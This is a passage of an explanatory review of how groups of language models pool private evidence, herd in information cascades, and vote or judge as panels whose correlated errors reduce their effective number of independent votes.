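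### Newer models and facts lost after the discussion

HiddenBench and Silo-Bench tested models from 2025, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do. Mansuri and colleagues report large gains from discussion on HiddenBench with newer models, but they also changed the prompt. It told each agent that the others held private information that the answer might depend on, marked the agent's own private fact as private, and asked in every round whether to reveal it. This resembles the structured exchange that had already raised GPT-4.1 to 80%, so the gains don't show that newer copies would share their facts in free conversation. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, but it places each of them with the same set of partner models, so it tests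 mixed teams rather than groups of copies.

A group can also lose a fact after a member has shared it but before the decision is made. Agents that work for a long time have to compress what they have learned, and *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) examines which evidence from a discussion survives when only limited memory is passed to the model that makes the decision. That model gave more weight to facts labelled as known to more members, and the labels alone were enough to produce the effect. Psychologists have found the same bias in human groups. This bias overcounts shared evidence, as the uncorrected sum does, and a memory that selected facts in the same way would drop the private ones first.

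## Would a group of different models pool private evidence better?

Groups of copies did badly in most of these experiments, but not necessarily because they were copies. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment were all different people, and they failed hidden profiles too. Some causes of failure would also affect a group of different models. For example, an agent in either kind of group may not know which of its facts the others lack.

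In theory, a mixed group could pool private evidence better or worse than a group of copies. Different models should start with different answers more often, so that at least one has to defend a minority view, and they are less likely to misread all the evidence in the same direction. But copies share a prior, so when one reports an unexpected number, the others can infer that it has seen evidence they haven't. In a mixed group, the number may instead come from a different way of interpreting evidence.

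### The comparison that would isolate sameness

An experiment on this question needs uniform and mixed groups, and it needs to test both kinds twice: once with all the facts given to every member, and once with the same facts divided among them. Suppose it gave these results (the figures are invented):

| | Every member has all the facts | Facts divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform groups | 80% | 30% |
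| Mixed groups | 85% | 50% |

The mixed groups lead by 20 points when the facts are divided and by 5 points when there is nothing to pool, perhaps because different models cancel out some of each other's misreadings. Subtracting that 5-point lead leaves about 15 points that would come from better pooling.

The groups also need members of equal ability, since a mixed group might do better because it contains a strong model. One remedy is to compare a group of models A, B and C with the average of three groups, each made of copies of one of those models. This equalises average ability but not the ability of the best member, so it works best with models that score about the same alone.

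No published experiment appears to cover all four conditions in this way. The most informative experiment on divided evidence is a set of prediction markets with both uniform and mixed teams.

### Pooling through a market price

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had teams of three language models bet on a yes/no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Three signals, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, together determined the answer. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. Every model knew the rules and was privately told some of the signals.

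The traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts any trade, so nobody has to wait for a partner. A Yes share pays £1 if the answer is yes, and a No share pays £1 if it is no. If traders hold Y Yes shares and N No shares, the price of a Yes share is

e^(0.01 × Y) / (e^(0.01 × Y) + e^(0.01 × N))

Buying Yes shares therefore raises the price. A trader who moves it from p to q gains 100 × ln(q/p) pounds if the answer is yes, and 100 × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is no. For example, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.75 earns £41 if the answer is yes and loses £69 if it is no. A trader who believes yes has probability b expects the most profit when b/q = (1 − b)/(1 − q), which means q = b. To maximize expected profit from the current trade, a trader should therefore move the price to its own probability. In effect, the traders take turns announcing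 their probabilities, as in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's model.

Galanis used four structures of increasing difficulty.

| Structure | Answer is yes if | Actual signals | Each trader sees | Correct price after each of the first three trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Its own signal | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | Its own signal | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
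| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Its own signal | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | The other two signals | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the easy structure, trader 1 sees a yes and moves the price to 0.75. Trader 2 infers from the price that trader 1 saw a yes and combines this with its own yes to get the answer.

The very hard structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's face or hat except their own. Trader 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are yes. The answer then depends on signal 1, so trader 1 says 0.5. If both had been no, the answer could not have been yes and trader 1 would have said 0, so everyone learns that at least one of signals 2 and 3 is yes. Trader 2 sees signals 1 and 3. If signal 3 had been no, trader 2 would have known that signal 2 was yes, and therefore the answer. Trader 2 instead leaves the price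 at 0.5, and trader 3 has to infer from the unchanged price that signal 3 is yes. Trader 3 has already seen that the first two are yes, so it now knows that all three are, and the price should fall to 0.

A 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky predicts that rational traders will get all four right in the long run. The theorem applies only to *separable* bets. A bet is not separable if, under some set of starting beliefs, every trader would expect the same price whatever it privately saw, while the true answer was still open. Kong and Schoenebeck's two-coin bet is not separable, because Alice and Bob both say 50% however their coins land. Galanis shows that all four structures are separable. The theorem holds for any opening price, and whether traders plan ahead or consider only the current trade.

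### What the markets achieved

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight uniform teams and four mixed ones. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to Gemini 3 Flash. The median price on the true outcome was close to 1 in the easy and medium structures, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the very hard one. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is right if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, confidently wrong if it was within 0.1 of the opposite answer, and undecided if it was within 0.1 of 0.5.

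| Structure and date | Right | Undecided | Confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy, April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium, January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium, April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard, January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard, April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very hard, January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very hard, April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

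The perfect score in the medium structure shows little about pooling. Trader 3 made the last trade in every market, and in this structure its own signal is enough to determine the answer. It could ignore the other two traders and set the price to 0.

In the very hard structure, the newer models were confidently wrong much less often but right no more often. Galanis describes this as a shift from confident error to indecision. Most of the April markets ended at a price of 0.5, which is what each trader's own two signals imply. They would have ended there if every trader had read its own evidence correctly and learned nothing from the others. Galanis compares this with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The models could describe the hat puzzle when asked, but their written comments gave no sign that they had recognised it in the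 market.

In half the markets, the traders could also post public comments. Three honest comments would have revealed the answer, yet allowing comments did not detectably change accuracy. But the traders were competing for profit, so they had a reason to hide their signals. Their public comments averaged 40 words, while their private notes averaged about 84. These markets therefore test whether models can infer evidence from each other's actions, and are only weak evidence of what cooperative groups would disclose.

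### What the mixed teams show

Galanis used a regression to estimate how several features of a market affected its error. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the final price on the true outcome. It is 0 for a price of 1, 0.69 for a price of 0.5, and at most about 34.5, for a price of almost 0. The median error was only 0.09, but a minority of markets with errors near the maximum raised the mean to 5.2.

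Two of the features describe the team. They are the average and the standard deviation of its members' abilities, as scored by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point of average ability lowered the mean error by 0.22. The standard deviation of ability had no detectable effect on the mean error (+0.04 per point, with a standard error of 0.23).

This doesn't rule out an effect of the spread. The widest spread in any team was 16.8 points, and even a conventional 95% interval for that team includes effects ranging from lowering the error by about 7 to raising it by about 8. That range is far wider than the mean error.

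The spread did have a small favourable effect in the worst markets. It lowered the 80th percentile of the error (the level that a fifth of markets exceed) by 0.05 per point, or about 0.9 for the team with the widest spread, whereas moving from the easy structure to the very hard one raised it by about 22. The effect is statistically significant, but the calculation doesn't allow for markets with the same team having similar errors. The effect also appears when Galanis adds a second wave of 1,728 markets, but those markets used the same four mixed teams, so they provide little evidence about other mixed teams.

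The regression also measures diversity by the spread of the models' scores, which is only loosely related to how similar their training was. Similar training is what matters for common misreadings. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different developers but both score 57, so a team of the two would have a spread of zero, just like a uniform team. A team of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash would count as very diverse because their scores are 25 points apart, even though they come from one developer and may well share much of their training data.

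The fixed trading order is another problem. In the team with the widest spread, the small model Qwen3 8B always traded last, after Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, so a bad final price could be due to Qwen trading last rather than to the mix of models.

The April markets offer a better comparison. One team contained all three frontier models, and each of the other three teams contained copies of just one of them, so the mixed team's average ability equals the average of the uniform teams. But Galanis analyses the four teams as one group, and each team had only 36 markets per structure. No market gave every trader all the signals, so even a clear lead for the mixed team wouldn't show whether it pooled the evidence better or made fewer mistakes with it.

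### Other partial comparisons

Few studies directly compare uniform and mixed groups on divided evidence. *Consilience* tests mixed groups on hidden profiles, but a controller decides which model should speak and what to ask. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which tests ways of combining predictions through bets, varies both the mix of models and the division of evidence but does not test every combination. In one scenario, four to twelve copies of one model answer a question, and only one copy, chosen at random, receives relevant context. In another, different models answer without any context, so they all have the same evidence. The two scenarios also use different datasets, so a difference in their results could have several causes.

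*Who Should Know What?* (2026) comes closer to crossing the factors. It studies how much information trading partners should receive. Four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) trade in all six mixed pairs and, in the same markets, with copies of themselves. In trades involving several resources, the strongest effects of disclosure were the same in mixed pairs as in pairs of copies. But every mixed pair that included Gemini gained less in total under full disclosure than under partial disclosure, whereas pairs of Gemini copies had benefited from full disclosure in auctions. The right amount of information may therefore depend on the partner. However, these agents were bargaining for themselves, and the study measures how much they gained from trade rather than whether they found a true answer.

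There is more evidence about groups whose members all have the same question and facts. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) improved accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions by choosing models whose errors overlapped less, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixed debate teams agreed less often than uniform ones. These results belong in the first column of the invented table, and any advantage mixed groups have there is not necessarily larger when the facts are divided. It is still unclear whether mixing models improves pooling itself.

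### Information cascades

A group can also lose private evidence even if its members differ. Suppose agents choose yes or no one after another. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier agents' choices, but not their signals. The first agent follows its signal. The second does too, because if its signal contradicts the first agent's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume an agent then follows its own signal.

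If the first two agents both choose yes, the third can infer that both had yes signals, which makes the probability of yes 84%. A no signal of its own would lower that only to 70%, so it chooses yes whatever its signal. Later agents therefore learn nothing from its choice. The fourth agent also starts from 84% and chooses yes, as does every agent after it.

*Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an *information cascade* as the point where an agent's decision no longer depends on its private signal. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) notes that in simple models like this one, a cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two. *Steering the Herd* (2025) states the condition in terms of the public belief, which is the probability everyone would give to one option being right if they knew only the earlier choices. If signals are right with probability q, a choice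 reveals the signal behind it only while the public belief is between 1 − q and q. Outside that range, the public belief stops changing.

When agents choose in turn and see each other's choices, with signals that are right 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong option in about 16% of cases (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²)). Adding more agents doesn't help, because even a thousand may use only the first two signals. If they pooled all their signals instead, they would almost never be wrong.

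Every agent in this example reasons perfectly, so better models alone would not prevent the failure. It happens because a choice between two options reveals much less than a probability does. If the agents announced exact probabilities, they would reveal their signals every time. Mixing models would help only if some members gave their own evidence more weight than the rule requires, as people seem to do. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker found that people in such experiments follow their own signal more often than is best for them. This makes the individual somewhat less accurate, but it lets later members learn from signals that would otherwise stay hidden.

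### Cascades among language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, proved that a sequence of agents forms a cascade in finite time if each uses a language model to read its evidence and a separate Bayesian program to decide. This remains true if the agents share a limited number of their private observations. But the Bayesian program does the updating, so the theorem doesn't cover language models that decide for themselves. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the standard theory fits such models badly, because it assumes that an agent takes account of all the information it receives from its network.

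The largest experiment on herding is in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). It adapted Music Lab, a study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. For each of 13 models, copies with varied personas saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In an independent run, 1,440 copies did this without seeing other copies' choices. In 16 other runs of 720 copies each, every copy saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of these runs also listed the most popular songs first.

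Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in these runs departed from those in the independent run. When copies saw only the counts, their recommendations departed on average about nine times as far as people's did, and four times as far when they also saw the songs in order of popularity. With the ordered list, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent run did, for all 13 models. People's choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 runs. Among the copies, the average change was close to zero with the ordered list, and its direction varied between models and runs.

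More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and recommended songs. Hashemi and colleagues' task also had no correct answer, so the copies had no private evidence about one. The experiment shows that seeing others' choices can pull copies away from their independent judgment, but it doesn't measure how often copies discard good evidence.

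Mansuri and colleagues found that their agents went along with the majority least often on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option. The agents did so most often on a medical benchmark where most private facts were neutral and even the crucial one was weak compared with the shared case description. Cascade theory predicts this pattern, because only strong private evidence can outweigh the majority's lead.

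Agents can also act alike without seeing each other. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of language models that choose freight carriers, notes that its agents share a prior, so that "the cascade is complete at t = 0". If twenty copies make the same choice, an observer can't tell whether they followed one another or would each have chosen it alone. Repeating the run with earlier choices hidden would show which. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, parallel populations of the same model chose among the same songs but ended up with different favourites, and the favourites differed far more between populations when copies could see earlier choices. If using the same model were the only cause of agreement, every population should have had much the same favourites. Hiding early choices would remove this kind of herding even in a uniform group. Mixing models might weaken it, but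 Hashemi and colleagues list mixed teams as untested.

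## How many independent opinions do several models give on one question?

In the experiments so far, the members of a group usually held different evidence. In a poll they all have the same evidence, so none of it can get lost. The result depends on how accurate the members are and how often they get the same questions wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for polling goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of nine voters is right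 90% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Voters are independent when one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Even voters who never communicate may not be independent, because some questions mislead all of them.

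Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two of them dissent on 61% of questions. If a panel disagrees much less than this, and the questions aren't easy, its members probably share their errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. When nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer to a yes/no question, that answer is right about 99.95% of the time. If the nine always err together, it is right only 70% of the time.

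### The effective number of votes

Real panels fall between these two extremes, and a formula from survey statistics shows where. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

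**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

A group of n voters has n effective votes when r = 0 and one when r = 1. For any r in between, the effective number rises as the group grows but never exceeds 1/r. Nine voters with an average correlation of 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, and adding more voters with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

| Voters | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.391 |
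| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 |

The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Even two fully independent voters, if they break ties with a coin toss, are right only as often on average as one of them alone. Accuracy first improves with the third vote, so a panel worth 2.2 votes should be only a little better than its average member.

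### Repeated samples of one model

When copies of a model get identical prompts, their answers to any one question are independent, because each is a separate random draw from the same distribution. But Condorcet's argument fails on questions that the model gets right less than half the time, where the majority is less likely to be right than a single copy.

Suppose a model is right in 90% of its runs on one set of questions, which makes up 70% of the total, and in 20% of its runs on a second set, which makes up the rest. A single copy then scores 69% overall. Three copies score 71% by majority vote, because the vote corrects some of the errors on the first set. But as the group grows, its score settles at 70%, because the majority gets every question in the first set right and every question in the second set wrong. Across all the questions, the correlation between two copies' errors is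 0.48, which caps the group at about 2.1 effective votes.

Developers nevertheless often use this kind of vote. In *self-consistency*, introduced by Wang and colleagues, one model works through a question several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the software returns the most common final answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports a typical improvement of 5–20% on benchmarks of school mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

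Voting works best when wrong answers differ from each other. The model in the first section's example lost large votes because it gave one particular wrong answer in 60% of its runs. If that 60% were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each would get 6%, and the right answer, at 40%, would almost always win a large vote, even though the model would be no more accurate. Voting therefore helps more with arithmetic slips, which tend to produce many different numbers, than with a misconception, which leads to the same wrong answer every time.

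### A test of voting without checkable answers

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether such votes make answers more truthful when there is no convenient way to check them. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per model for each question and type of prompt. They repeated everything at a second temperature (which controls how random the sampling is).

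They combined the samples by five rules. The first was majority vote. The second took the answer given with the highest stated confidence, the third weighted each vote by its confidence, and the fourth weighted each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be. The fifth, called Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. For example, if 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people on average predict that 92% will say so, the rule picks "no", which is correct. This rule works when an informed minority knows both the answer and the common mistake. Copies of one model have no such minority, because they all know the same things.

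No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table averages the results for individual models at the higher temperature.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Majority of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (factual questions) | 100 | 72% | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 20% | 19% |
| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 100 | 51% | 50% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 64% | 46% |

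Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, didn't produce a consistent gain either.

The drop on Com2Sense is hard to believe. For GPT-OSS-20B, it would mean that the model answered correctly in roughly 39% of its runs on questions the vote got wrong. With votes that close, the majority answer should often change from one set of samples to the next, but on this benchmark it changed between temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. It seems more likely that the two columns were calculated differently.

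Humanity's Last Exam is a special case because it includes only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. A yes/no question passes such a filter when models choose the wrong answer, so scores far below 50% are expected. These scores show that other models fail the same questions, but not how often majorities are wrong in general. The forecasting result follows from the models being no better than chance, since taking a vote among guesses doesn't make them more accurate, even when the guesses are independent.

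Across all four benchmarks, the most common answer differed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature varies the answers superficially without producing independent errors. They may be right, but this number doesn't establish it, because majorities of 25 are stable whether or not the voters share their errors. If 25 voters were independent and each right 70% of the time, two separate majority votes on the same question would disagree in 3.4% of cases.

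The experiment also used only yes/no questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe this as the most favourable setting for polling, but it is closer to the least favourable for self-consistency, because all wrong responses to a question give the same answer. The basic prompt asked for a one-word answer, whereas self-consistency compares separate chains of reasoning. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a majority's score is around ten points, so the experiment could miss a gain at the low end of the usual range.

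Self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, as it often is in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues have data from 200 samples on each of 128 problems per mathematics benchmark. In their data on MATH, a set of competition problems, the most common answer was wrong on only 4–26% of problems, depending on the model. They argue that combining answers succeeds in mathematics because a checker can filter out the wrong ones, but self-consistency uses no checker.

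### Agreement about random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree on questions with no correct answer. They generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters, showed each to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Shared knowledge can't explain any agreement on these questions.

Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of up to 0.35. If both models pick the four letters equally often, they should match on 25% of the strings by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 means they match on about 51%. Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter doesn't explain the agreement. The models must be reacting to the same features of the strings.

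Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to biases that the models share, apart from any shared knowledge. The bias could be as trivial as choosing a letter that appears in the string. The test doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same source. The mathematics results are better evidence on that point. On 53% of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer, although they could have written almost anything.

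### Nine judges

Developers often use a language model as a *judge*, to grade or compare other models' outputs, and some use a panel of judges to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the judges on one such panel were of each other. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

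The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the panel the 2.18 effective votes calculated above. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one.

Kohli also simulated nine judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. That panel would have been right 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. The simulation gives judges a higher error rate on pairs that divided the human annotators, but this accounts for only 7% of the gap. It doesn't adjust for pairs that are easy for people but hard for models, so errors on those count as a failure of independence. That is reasonable for measuring how much evidence the panel's agreement provides, but it doesn't rule out difficulty as a cause.

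All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli also tried giving more weight to more accurate judges and estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, but these methods closed at most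 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

### Are these really errors?

A judge's answer counts as an error when it differs from the human majority's, but the majority may be wrong or the pair ambiguous. Only 179 of the 1,000 pairs had at least 80% agreement among the annotators. When all nine judges disagreed with the majority, they very often answered "contradiction", so they may apply a different standard from the annotators for what counts as a contradiction.

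Two further results suggest that the objection explains only part of the correlation. The panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear pairs, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

Fixed labels can also be wrong, though, and every judge that answers correctly is then counted as mistaken. Suppose judges err independently on 5% of the items in a two-choice benchmark, and 3% of its labels are wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33, even though their actual errors are uncorrelated. The effect is strongest when judges are accurate, because wrong labels account for a larger share of their measured errors. The panel scored 92.7% on RewardBench, so even a few wrong labels there could account for much of the correlation.

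Kohli reports that panels of ten human annotators have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence benchmarks in the study, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because the annotators' own majority defines the right answer, so nearly all of them can never be wrong about the same sentence pair. If most annotators misread a pair, their answer counts as correct, and a model that reads it differently is marked wrong. Human annotators may well be more independent than models, but this comparison can't show by how much.

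### A panel of 21 judges

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different developers, each with three different prompts, as 21 judges to check product data for Amazon. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as a colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The study therefore compares copies of one model given different prompts with different models on the same task.

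The errors of two copies of one model with different prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. By the formula, three copies with different prompts count as about 1.5 effective votes, and three different models as about 1.8. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 88.0% for the average single judge to 89.9% for three copies with different prompts and 91.8% for three different models. The whole panel had an error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes.

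This panel clearly beat its best judge, which Kohli's did not.

| | Kohli, nine judges | Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Average judge | 67.5% | 88.0% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 92.1% |
| Whole panel | 72.0% | 95.2% |
| Three independent average judges | 75% | 96% |

The last row is calculated for yes/no questions, so it is only a rough guide to tasks with three labels. Still, each panel does better than its average judge and slightly worse than three independent judges would, about as expected from its effective number of votes. Whether a panel beats its best judge depends on how much better that judge is than the others. On another set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%, while Kohli's panel scored 77.7%.

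The Amazon labels also favour the panel. Software had generated each product description to fit a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of the products. If the software and the majority made the same mistake, the panel counted as right, and a judge that disagreed counted as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 3%. Applying the overturn rates to the whole dataset lowers the panel's score to about 93%. The best judge would match that only if it was right on roughly three-quarters of the products that the panel got wrong in this way. The panel's lead is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks.

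### Two diverse agents against sixteen copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of up to 16 agents on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. It used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and varied whether the agents had different models, different personas, such as "careful logician", or both. The table shows the majority-vote results.

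| Group | Agents needed to match 16 uniform copies | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies with the same prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Copies with different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two diverse agents thus did slightly better than 16 copies, and the result was similar when the agents debated instead of voting. This is unlikely to be because their errors cancelled out, since a vote between two agents is exactly as accurate as the two agents are on average if ties are settled at random. The pair's lead must therefore come from its personas, the way ties were settled or the choice of models. The score for 16 copies is an average over all three models, but a pair can contain only two of them, so a pair without the weakest model would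 have a higher average accuracy even before voting.

The larger mixed groups are better evidence that combining models helps, but they too are compared with an average. Yang and colleagues give a comparison with the best single model for one benchmark, Formal Logic. In debates of four or more agents with personas, the mixed group beat the best single model by 5 to 14 points. In votes, it ranged from 2 points behind to 4 points ahead, on a test where each question was worth 0.8 points. A mixed vote there was about as good as a vote among copies of the best model, which is also roughly what Kohli found on the first set of sentence pairs. A mixed vote is still useful when nobody knows which model is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers.

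Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of *effective channels*, which they estimate from the agents' texts without knowing the right answers. Another model first converts each agent's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then put the similarities between all pairs of vectors in a matrix, divide it by the number of agents and take its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to one. The estimate is

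K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λᵢ × log₂ λᵢ

If all the texts have the same meaning, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and K* is 1. If n texts have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and K* is n. For two texts with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives K* = 1.22.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, voting groups of copies had an average K* of 1.20 and an accuracy of 81.3%, while groups with different models and personas had 1.52 and 87.5%. Personas alone raised K* to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Different models alone raised K* less, to 1.25, but accuracy more, by 2.5 points. A persona can change how an agent writes without changing which questions it gets wrong. K* measures how much the agents' texts differ, so a group can have a high K* but few effective votes if its agents make the same errors.

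### Where combining answers helps

Errors can cancel more easily in numerical estimates than in labels, because one model can guess too high where another guesses too low. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, had three models estimate people's weights, the mass of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, and the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. On average, the median of the three models' answers was better than 68% of individual guesses. Sampling at higher temperatures did not help significantly, presumably because averaging repeated samples from one model does not remove its bias.

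Forecasts can also lie on either side of the truth, but a simple average doesn't always help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions and scored them by average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better). On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average scored 0.313. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', rather than to the more accurate ones.

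Douven concludes that the improvement comes from models whose errors complement each other. It could also come from reducing overconfidence. A forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.25. The simple average did worse than that, and the learned weights did only slightly better. A formula that combines just two models scored 0.243, but it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. Much of its advantage may come from avoiding extreme forecasts, as with the correction that moved InfoDelphi's forecasts back towards 30%.

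Repeated sampling is most useful when something other than a vote can pick out the right answer, such as a test that a program must pass. The group then needs only one correct sample. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that if wrong solutions sometimes pass the test, accuracy has a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise. For example, if 10% of a model's programs are correct and always pass, and 5% of its incorrect programs also pass, then only about 69% of the programs that pass are correct, however many the model writes.

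Votes can also show which answers need checking. In both panels of judges, disagreement was a clearer warning of error than agreement, though *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning sign. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the sentence pairs on which it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the pairs that divided it. In the Amazon study, the expert checked 100 unanimous answers and overturned none, and the panel was right on only 65% of the products for which no answer had half the votes. Sending divided cases to a person catches many errors but misses those that all the judges share. Shared errors were rare in the product data but made up about one in eleven of the unanimous answers on the sentence pairs.

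## Why do models with shared training make the same mistakes?

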